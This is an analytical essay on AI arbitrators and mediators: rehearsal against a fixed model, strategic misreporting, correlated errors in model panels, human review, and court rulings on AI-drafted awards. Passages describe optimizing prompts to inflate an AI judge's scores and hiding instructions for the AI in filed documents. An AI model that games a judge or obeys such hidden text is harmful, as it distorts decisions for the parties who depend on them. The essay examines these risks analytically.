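### Rehearsing against the arbiter

Lawyers already rehearse important cases before mock panels, but the people on those panels don't decide the case, and a lawyer can't privately ask the real arbitrator how ten different drafts would do. If the arbiter is a fixed model that anyone can use, such as the ones Hall proposes for prediction markets, a party can privately test all ten drafts on the arbiter itself.

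Suppose each draft of a claim in a close case has a 30% chance of winning. A party that tries ten very different drafts in rehearsal has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of finding at least one that wins there. The actual chance would be lower because the drafts all rely on the same facts. A draft might also win in rehearsal by luck and lose in the real case.

If the provider makes the model fully reproducible, a losing party can verify the decision, but that element of luck also disappears. A draft that won in rehearsal will win again if the rest of the file is the same. The party that files last benefits most because it can rehearse with the other side's actual papers, while earlier filers have to guess what their opponent will write.

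#### Evidence that rehearsal works

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer Swiss law exam questions and an AI judge mark the answers. The answering model then used the judge's feedback to rewrite its own instructions. After six rounds, marks on 2,541 new questions had risen by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. Because the rewritten instructions worked on new questions, an insurer could probably develop instructions like these once and use them in thousands of disputes. A homeowner with a single dispute would have much less reason to do this.

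It is unclear whether the answers became legally sounder. The tuned instructions also raised a second AI judge's scores by 1 to 12 points, which could mean either that the answers had improved or that the two judges favor similar answers. Some instructions developed with the stricter judge contained invented legal terms, so at least part of what the models learned had little to do with law.

Research on AI reviewers of scientific papers raises the same question. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper without adding new science. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a more favourable result. An AI system revised 30 papers over several rounds, and the average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best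 revision of each paper. Scores from a second AI reviewer showed a similar upward trend, which the researchers interpret as real improvement.

When an author revises a submission in response to an AI reviewer's criticism and the score rises, the gain probably comes partly from fixing real faults and partly from learning what the reviewer happens to like. A higher score from a second AI reviewer is only weak evidence that the submission improved, because Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Choosing the best of several revisions also exaggerates the gain, because some of the highest scores are due to luck.

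Some systems already include this kind of rehearsal. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), a simulated court, AI lawyers revise their arguments over three scored rounds and submit the highest-scoring version. A party could also try to cheat by hiding instructions to the AI in its documents, as some scientists have done in their papers. But a provider can forbid this and search for hidden text.

#### The Resolution Simulator

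A party could also use the Resolution Simulator to rehearse its case. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator", and the association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists "testing strategies" among its uses. One party can upload papers for both sides, including the arguments it expects from its opponent. The law firm Dechert advises parties to use the simulator to "trial-run their dispute packages" and to write their submissions with "AI readability in mind", using clear headings and concise statements.

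Much of this is harmless or even useful, since clearer submissions help everyone and a party that loses every rehearsal may decide to settle. The simulator leaves out the human arbitrator, who can reject a draft award. Nobody appears to have tested whether parties who use the simulator do better in real cases.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* raises concerns about confidentiality, AI bias and pressure to settle. A party with more resources could use a simulated decision to push its opponent into accepting poor terms, even though the decision isn't binding and the opponent never agreed to the process. The article contrasts this with SCC Express, where a human expert gives an assessment within 21 days, but only if both sides consent.

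The association could reduce the advantage by giving both sides the same number of free simulations. It could also run the simulator on a different model version from the one that decides real cases. This would make rehearsal less reliable, but it would also make the simulator worse at predicting results, which is its legitimate purpose. Keeping the deciding model secret would make rehearsal even harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from testing the model.

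### Misleading a mediator

In mediation, a party can gain by misstating what it would accept. Suppose two business partners have fallen out, and one is buying the other's share. The seller would accept $40,000 or more, and thinks the most the buyer would pay is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100,000. An AI mediator privately asks each partner for their limit and, if a deal is possible, sets the price halfway between the two limits. The buyer answers honestly.

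| | Seller reports $40,000 (honest) | Seller reports $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 60% | 40% |
| Buyer's average limit when there is a deal | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Average price | $55,000 | $70,000 |
| Seller's average gain per deal | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Seller's average gain, counting failed deals as $0 | $9,000 | $12,000 |

The seller does better by lying. But if the buyer's limit is between $40,000 and $60,000, the lie prevents a deal that would have benefited both.

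The mediator could remove the temptation to lie by basing each side's price only on the limit the other side reports. If the seller reports a limit of $40,000 and the buyer reports $70,000, the seller would receive $70,000 and the buyer would pay $40,000. Neither could get a better price by lying, but someone else would have to provide the $30,000 difference.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can avoid this problem entirely. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own limit and the possible limits overlap, so that neither can be sure in advance whether a deal is worth making. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

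- both sides do best by being honest;
- every deal that would benefit both sides goes ahead;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to contribute money.

The theorem still applies if a mediator lets the parties lie and corrects for it. The mediator could build the same exaggerations into its rule and reach the same results from honest answers, so the theorem would cover that rule too.

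The loss can be moderate. If the seller's limit is also equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, the best rule that needs no outside money closes a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25,000 above the seller's. This rule misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the total possible gain.

Many parties deal with each other repeatedly, which may reduce the loss, although the theorem still applies to the relationship as a whole. A supplier that exaggerates its costs every month will lose some sales, and its customers will eventually stop believing it. A mediator could also compare what each party said it would accept with what it later accepted. These checks help much less when the parties won't deal again, as with partners who are splitting up or a homeowner and a builder after a bad job.

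Another reply is that real people can't calculate the most profitable lie. Forethought suggests designing the mediator so that parties find it hard to identify when lying would pay. That may work with people, but is less likely to work if each side has its own AI delegate and the mediator is a fixed model that anyone can use. A delegate could run thousands of practice negotiations with the mediator to find out which false limit gets the best price.

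## Errors shared between models, panels of models and referral to people

Tactics that persuade one AI judge can fail with another, so rehearsing against the arbiter is harder when several different models decide the case. This is one reason to replace a single AI arbiter with a panel, as the Kleros researchers have urged. The more common reason is accuracy. Running one model eleven times averages out its random variation but leaves its biases in place. Different models may have different biases, so two of them could outvote a third when it makes a mistake.

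### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical support for panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right 98.8% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the accuracy of an independent panel's majority approaches 100% as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

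The theorem depends heavily on independence. Suppose that in 60% of cases all three judges rely on the same reasoning and are right or wrong together, while in the other 40% they err independently. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.896 = 0.838

In this example, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, so using a panel gains 3.8 percentage points instead of 9.6.

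### A panel of three models on settled bets

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested a panel of three models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi, a US prediction market, had already settled. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B read the same search results, and each gave a yes or no answer with a confidence level. Kota combined their answers by simple majority and by a vote weighted by confidence. In a separate test, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

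| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| Simple majority | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. The weighted vote actually got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the published counts imply a *p*-value of at least 0.06 on a sign test, so it could be due to chance.

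The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. Based on Kota's figures, all three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about 7 if their errors had been independent. No voting rule can correct a unanimous mistake. When the models split two to one, the majority overruled a mistaken model on 122 questions and a correct one on 89.

Some of these shared errors came from the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered no. In other cases the models had the evidence and misjudged it in the same way. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because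 no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

An arbitration panel could fail in both ways, since its members would all read the same case file. If every model on the panel required strict proof, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the Kleros experiment, the panel would rule unanimously against the Lemon customer with the dormant card.

#### Whether debate made the panel worse

Kota attributes the poor result after debate to confident models leading others to abandon correct answers, but the figures don't support this as the main cause. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The net loss of two answers is far too small to explain a drop of about seven percentage points.

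Most of the drop seems to have happened before the debate began. In the debate test, the models gave the same first answer to 1,002 questions, and 80% of those answers were right, compared with 88% of the unanimous answers in the test without debate. The debate test used different prompts, which may explain the gap. The results suggest that debate didn't help these models, but they give little evidence that it harmed them.

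#### Differences between subjects

The panel's accuracy varied far more between subjects than between voting methods.

| Subject | Questions | Weighted vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

Newspapers report who won a match, but questions about companies and cryptocurrencies often had vague criteria or thin evidence. A program that answered no to all 1,189 questions would have scored 59%, so the panel's 58% on companies is poor. On elections, the best single model scored 95.0%, and the panel scored lower because its vote overruled some of that model's correct answers.

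All three models were small or already old. The results tables label GPT-5 Nano as GPT-4o, which leaves some doubt about which OpenAI model Kota used. The answer key consists of Kalshi's own rulings, so in a case like the dispute over Zelensky's suit, a model that read the contract differently from Kalshi would be marked wrong even if its reading was better.

### Stronger models and larger panels

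Better models make fewer mistakes, but they seem to share more of those that remain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on a general set of comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

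On that set, the majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their individual average of 92%. On a set of comparisons about safety, the models averaged 71% individually, but their majority vote was right only 68.0% of the time. A majority vote can do worse than the average member when two models often make the same mistake and the third does not.

Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges made from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, but by the effective-sample-size formula, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Adding small models to a panel of leading ones brought in more independent evidence, because the two groups shared few errors. But a mixed panel of eleven scored lower than the three leading models on the general comparisons (91.5%), though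 higher on the safety ones (71.3%). A provider would have to test each panel on the kind of dispute it handles to know which is better.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This is partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An arbitration provider that used both might therefore gain little from the second.

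The closest evidence from law comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without access to legal sources. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so voting was much better than picking a model at random, and the researchers' conclusion that it doesn't help is too harsh. Voting didn't help anyone who already knew which model was best. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right about 98% of the time.

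On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. Disagreement between models is therefore more useful for flagging hard cases than for deciding them.

### Deciding which cases to refer to a person

A referral rule sends a case from the AI to a human decision-maker if the case meets conditions set in advance. Kota's results show how such a rule might work. The table divides the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

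| | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

Kota proposes that the panel should decide only the unanimous, high-confidence questions, which make up 47% of the total, and that people should decide the rest. To see what the panel would do with the rest, subtract its successes. The weighted vote was right on 992 of all 1,189 questions and on 551 of the 563 easy ones:

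(992 − 551) / (1,189 − 563) = 441 / 626 ≈ 70%

The overall score of 83% therefore combines a group of questions on which the panel was almost always right with a larger group on which it was wrong three times in ten. An easier caseload would make these errors even harder to see. If 90% of a provider's disputes were as easy as the first group, it could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy while still getting three in ten of the contested cases wrong. An arbitrator's judgement matters most in those disputes, and parties are less likely to settle them.

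Referring only the split decisions would be cheaper, but no person would see any of the 114 unanimous errors. Adding the confidence test reduces the number of unseen errors to 12. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kota chose the cut-off and measured its success on the same questions. A provider should set the cut-off using old cases and test it on new ones.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer and be confident in it. In a small exploratory test on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 questions. When models from the two companies shared a wrong answer, their confidence in it tended to be high. People should therefore also check a random sample of the cases that the rule leaves to the AI.

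Kota's models had to answer yes or no even when the sources were inadequate, which is part of the problem. Kota suggests letting them report that the evidence is insufficient. This could be useful in arbitration, because an arbitrator who notices that a document is missing can often ask for it before deciding the case.

### What human reviewers add

The benefit of referral depends on how accurately people answer the referred questions. If they were right on 95% of the 626 questions, overall accuracy would rise from 83% to 96%. The 95% is an assumption, because Kota did not test people on these questions. If they simply approved the panel's answers, overall accuracy would stay at 83%.

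The American Arbitration Association has a person review every draft award instead of only the doubtful ones. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes its technology chief: "the whole concept of an AI arbitrator is to let the AI lead", with a human to "review and validate" the output. Reviewing every draft may make mistakes harder to catch than referral does. Only one in 47 answers to Kota's easy questions was wrong, so a reviewer could easily have got used to approving them. Almost one in three of the referred answers was wrong, so a reviewer would soon learn to look carefully.

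According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest form of oversight, but it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. The paper lists several known remedies. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. Managers can limit workloads and audit a sample of approvals.

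People who review court cases without AI also miss errors. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. A creditor can win a default judgment when the debtor doesn't respond. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the creditor should have received less.

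The researchers then built an assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who didn't. So AI help doesn't have to make reviewers careless. Worledge and colleagues based the design on earlier findings that people rely too much on free-form explanations but catch more mistakes when they can check the evidence themselves. Most of the requirements were checkable facts, such as whether the file contained a signed declaration. Highlighted passages would help less with judgments such as whether a builder's delay was reasonable.

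Evidence about judges is also fairly reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have had at most a very modest effect on judges and finds no sign of over-reliance. One study it cites found that the scores' influence declined over time. But studies of risk scores can't show how arbitrators will respond to draft awards. A risk score is one number that a judge considers while making a decision, whereas a draft award is a finished decision that an arbitrator only has to sign.

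### When many institutions use one model

When many institutions rely on the same model, its errors can fall on the same people every time, and even a careful provider can't fix this. Suppose a tenant has separate disputes with a landlord, a bank, an insurer and a phone company, and deserves to win all four. If four human arbitrators each wrongly reject 5% of good claims, and do so independently, the tenant's chance of losing all four is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Now suppose one model decides all four disputes. It also rejects 5% of good claims, but always from the same people, because it misreads the way they write. One in 20 tenants with four good claims would then lose all four.

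The total number of wrong decisions is the same in both cases, so no institution would notice anything unusual in its own error rate. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that such exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even when overall accuracy is high.

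Commercial systems already share errors to some degree, though real models don't reject exactly the same people every time. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined speech recognition systems from IBM, Google and Microsoft. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings in one set of spoken digits, whereas about 2.7% would be expected if their errors were independent. Upgrades didn't much help the users whom every system failed. Across all the tasks in the study, only 10% of the mistakes an improved system corrected were ones its competitors also made.

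Human decision-makers don't always provide the variety that models lack. Toups and colleagues also compared AI systems with dermatologists on the same skin images, and found that the dermatologists were more likely than the systems to all be right or all be wrong about an image. The judges in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment, by contrast, disagreed widely about the same defendants, so a defendant whom one judge would have treated harshly had a good chance of getting a milder judge next time.

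In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan offer the main defence of using one algorithm everywhere. They point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose. A shared algorithm may change who is left out but not how many. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many interacting ones.

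The argument about numbers doesn't carry over well to arbitration, because a tenant who wins a deposit back takes nothing from the next tenant, whereas a job given to one candidate is unavailable to the others. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single ranking would probably exclude more people where places aren't limited, as with film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. The point about finding discrimination does carry over, provided that someone with access to the model looks for it.

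Using different models would help, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used different models, about a fifth still got none. If the firms had chosen at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of that fifth may have been unsuitable for the job.

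In arbitration, parties may not know whether two providers use different models. The American Arbitration Association's system reportedly runs on OpenAI's models, and a competitor could offer the same ones under its own brand. A customer who lost before one provider might choose another for the next dispute and unknowingly get the same model. If providers had to name the underlying model, the customer could ask for one from a different developer. But the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are closely correlated, which suggests that a different developer's model would often make the same mistake.

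## Consent, legal authority and disputes over contested values

An arbitrator can make the loser of a contract dispute pay because the parties have agreed to obey the award and a court will enforce it. A stranger who correctly worked out who should win would have no such power, and neither would an AI arbiter at first, even if it were always accurate and consistent. Someone would have to give the AI authority, and the losing side would need some reason to accept the result. In a few disputes, the parties would also disagree about what counts as a correct answer, so accuracy alone couldn't settle them.

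### An award that rested on invented authorities

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because it concluded that the arbitrator had let an AI decide the case. *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned Osman, a company that provided adult care for a public health body. Osman claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The contract required a written notice of disagreement within 90 days. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice did not go out until August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

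The arbitrator cited an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award to support this ruling. None of the five existed, and the arbitrator cited nothing else in their own reasoning.

Osman and its trade association first argued that the 90-day limit broke a Quebec law against shortening limitation periods by contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. Quebec courts, like American ones, don't overturn an award for an ordinary mistake of law, and an appeal court had already upheld a similar notice clause. Another arbitrator's contrary decision on the same issue was not a reason to annul the award either.

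The second argument succeeded. Osman and the association said they had not received the procedure they agreed to, because the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to an AI. Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not do this. Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's experience and integrity, so they can expect that person to decide. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their opinion. They may use clerks and research assistants, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons.

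Nobody had direct proof that the arbitrator had used AI, and the health body argued that the court needed expert evidence. Sheehan inferred the use of AI on the balance of probabilities, because every authority the ruling relied on was fictitious. The invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so a proper check might have led to a different decision. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who may well dismiss the claim again, this time citing real cases.

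Sheehan wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator had made only minimal use of AI or had used it on a less important issue, and he quoted another judge's view that helpful technology should be "regulated rather than banned and stigmatized". Some of his general remarks about AI, such as that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, fit older software better than language models. Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that language models can also be rigid in practice, but the cause is different, and changing the instructions changes the result.

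*ARIHQ v Santé Québec* appears to be the first case in which a court has set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog. The Quebec provision the court applied closely resembles provisions in the UNCITRAL Model Law and the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may follow its reasoning.

#### What changes if the parties agree to an AI

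The Quebec decision depends on what the parties had agreed to. They had chosen a person to decide, and the court concluded that they got something else. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that parties could instead agree to give an AI some or all of the power to decide. The losing party would then have very little room to seek annulment on this ground.

The same AI-drafted award could be valid in one case and open to annulment in another, depending on what the parties signed. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises arbitrators not to delegate tasks such as legal analysis to an AI if this could influence their decisions. The American Arbitration Association's system performs that kind of analysis in every case, but its users have agreed to it in advance.

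Judges don't have this option, because their authority doesn't come from the parties. The Quebec Superior Court quotes the Canadian Judicial Council's rule that judges may not delegate decisions to assistants or computer programs, "regardless of their capabilities". Under that rule, even a perfect record would not entitle an AI to decide a court case.

#### Proving that an arbitrator used AI

An American consumer made a similar complaint against the video game company Valve in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. His contract promised a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons. He argued that the arbitrator had relied on AI and so exceeded the powers the contract gave. Exceeding those powers is one of the few grounds for setting aside an award under US law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the arguments.

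The evidence of AI use was thin. The award contained claims that neither side had made, including one about horror elements in Roblox, which LaPaglia's lawyers described as a children's game. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph, and the response was that features of the text suggested an AI. Valve replied that this was one paragraph of a 27-page award, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations.

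The court dismissed *LaPaglia* in December 2025 without ruling on the merits. According to Bloomberg Government, the case raised no question of federal law, and the sum in dispute did not reach the $75,000 that would otherwise have let a federal court hear it. The case is therefore no guide to whether an arbitrator's undisclosed use of AI invalidates an award in the United States.

Invented cases are much better evidence that an arbitrator used AI than a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph, which is poor evidence, because anyone can look the cases up. But in both disputes the suspicion arose only because the award contained visible mistakes. An arbitrator who secretly signed a model's draft would leave no such trace if the draft cited only real cases. Better models will therefore make secret delegation harder to detect and probably more tempting.

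### Statutes and draft rules

California's SB 574 prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to a generative AI tool. It also prohibits them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case file without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties. The bill became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 574* (2026).

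Concern about invented citations helps explain the law. *SB 574* (2026), a July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving material that an AI had made up. The analysis also records that the American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. The law firm Reed Smith wrote that an earlier version would prevent California-based arbitrations from using the association's AI Arbitrator.

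It is less clear how the final law treats parties who both want an AI to decide. The official summary mentions no exception for them, and the phrase "any part" is broad. A provider could argue that an arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft at the parties' request hasn't delegated anything, because the parties chose to use the AI. If courts reject this argument, the law will protect people from secret delegation but also deny two well-informed companies a cheap service they both want.

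The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps courts interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration and mediation. The Act allows these systems, but their providers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is December 2, 2027. Before that date, an AI arbiter can start work in Europe without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though ordinary arbitration law still applies to its awards.

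On June 3, 2026, India's Supreme Court published draft rules on the use of AI in the country's courts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, by the lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, describes the 57 regulations as the most detailed attempt yet by any judiciary to separate permitted uses of AI from prohibited ones. Under the draft, AI must stay "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable. A month later, the Supreme Court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on AI-generated material as if it were a precedent.

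The draft covers courts, and Singh and Sharma argue that arbitration shouldn't simply copy it. A court is a single public institution, while in arbitration the lawyers, the arbitrators and the institution that runs the case all use AI for different purposes. They also think existing arbitration guidelines define the boundary between assisting and deciding only in general terms. Having an AI draft a timetable is clearly assistance. Having it summarize each side's case is harder to classify, because the arbitrator may never see an argument the summary omits.

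### When one party chooses the model

An AI arbiter's authority comes from the parties' consent, but in most consumer contracts the company's lawyers write the arbitration clause and the customer accepts it with the rest of the contract. In their Wolters Kluwer article, Ast, George and Dean warn that a company has every incentive to name a model that tends to rule in its favour.

If the win rates from the experiment held, a company with 1,000 similar complaints could reduce the number of successful customers by about 90 without bribing anyone or altering the model. It would only have to name Claude Opus 4.8 as arbitrator instead of 4.7.

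#### How firms choose human arbitrators

Firms already seem to gain from choosing human arbitrators. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines two decades of disputes between American consumers and securities firms, in which both sides choose from a randomly generated list of arbitrators. A 2019 draft by Egan and colleagues, based on roughly 9,000 cases, found that some arbitrators consistently favour the industry and others consistently favour consumers. Firms appear to use this information when they choose. A firm that is often in arbitration has many chances to learn which arbitrators favour the industry, while a customer may go through arbitration only once.

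Egan and colleagues also modelled how the two sides choose arbitrators. In the 2018 version of the paper, they used the model to estimate that selecting arbitrators without either side's input would raise consumers' awards by $60,000 on average. About 40% of that, or $24,000, comes from the pool of arbitrators, which leans towards the industry because arbitrators compete to be chosen. Even a consumer who knew every arbitrator's history could not avoid this part of the loss. These figures come from the model, not from a real change in the rules.

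Choosing an AI could give companies a larger advantage. A securities firm has to choose arbitrators from a random list, while a company writing its own contract can name any model. It can first test each model on thousands of its old complaints, which it could not do with human arbitrators. Consumer groups could run similar tests on any model open to the public, but without the company's files.

The bias in the pool could carry over to AI arbitrators. An arbitration provider that relies on companies for its business has a reason to offer a model that companies like. Providers might end up with company-friendly systems even if no company asked for them, because those systems won more contracts.

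#### Disclosure, approved lists and challenges

Ast, George and Dean suggest adapting the safeguards that arbitration already uses for people. Providers would disclose the model and version in the record of each case. Institutions would keep lists of approved models with known characteristics. A party could challenge a model if its known leanings created a reasonable suspicion of imbalance.

Disclosure takes little effort, and the other safeguards depend on it. But few customers would learn much from a model's name and version number. Egan and colleagues found that giving parties more choice of arbitrators would help informed consumers and hurt uninformed ones, and a choice of AI models would probably have the same effect. Disclosure is more likely to help customers indirectly, by letting consumer groups and regulators test the named version and publish the results.

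An approved list can keep out the worst models, but a company that can pick freely from it will still pick the one it likes best. The institution could remove that advantage by assigning a model at random. This would bring back some of the luck that a single model was meant to remove, because two customers with the same claim might get different models and different results. The institution could instead use one approved model for everyone, but then it would matter a great deal who approved it.

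A right to challenge a model needs a workable test of bias. A company's high win rate doesn't prove bias, because the company may have deserved to win. Comparing the model with others on the same files gives better evidence, though it doesn't show which model is right. Ast, George and Dean leave open who could bring a challenge and on what grounds. The stakes would be much higher than in a challenge to one arbitrator, because disqualifying a model could affect every case it was due to decide.

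Asking for consent after a dispute arises is a simpler protection. The American Arbitration Association does this in its AI cases unless the other side has already agreed, so a customer who distrusts the system can refuse it. A customer who agreed to an AI arbiter years earlier, in a long list of terms, no longer has that choice.

### Whether people find AI decisions fair

A losing party who thinks the process was unfair is more likely to resist the award or avoid the provider next time. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments on how fair ordinary people consider human and AI judges. Other things being equal, participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The preference for human judges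 was related mainly to a belief that they would decide more accurately and thoroughly, and less to softer qualities such as warmth.

This is fairly encouraging for AI arbiters, because a provider can add a hearing and a clear explanation to its process. In the American Arbitration Association's documents-only system, letting both sides respond to the draft reasoning might make the process feel fairer and would give them a chance to catch mistakes.

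The participants judged cases they had only read about, so they had no stake in the outcome. People who have just lost a deposit may react differently. The experiments also predate the widespread use of chatbots, and attitudes could have moved in either direction since.

A provider could also make people more satisfied without improving its decisions. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner warned that AI systems give plausible legal arguments but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations" for their decisions. If they aren't, an explanation may earn more trust than it deserves. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggested that human judges have the same problem.

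Surveys of people who work in arbitration show fairly broad support for limited uses of AI. Singh and Sharma cite a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI help in calculating damages, costs and interest. Support was lower, at 66%, for using AI to summarise the parties' submissions, which requires more judgement.

A 2026 survey found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) presents this as an effect of experience, but people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it. The association also sells an AI arbitration service. Professionals' trust is also weak evidence of how a losing customer would feel.

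### The Venezuelan election and the choice of authority

Traders who bet on Venezuela's election disagreed about both the evidence and whether the contract should follow official information or credible reporting. In Hall's account for a16z crypto, critics accused the system that resolved the dispute of ignoring the rules, and some called it "judge, jury, and executioner".

A judge's record on ordinary elections can't settle this, and adding the Venezuelan case to that record wouldn't help. People marking the decision as correct or incorrect would first have to choose between the two sources, and they would disagree for the same reason the traders did.

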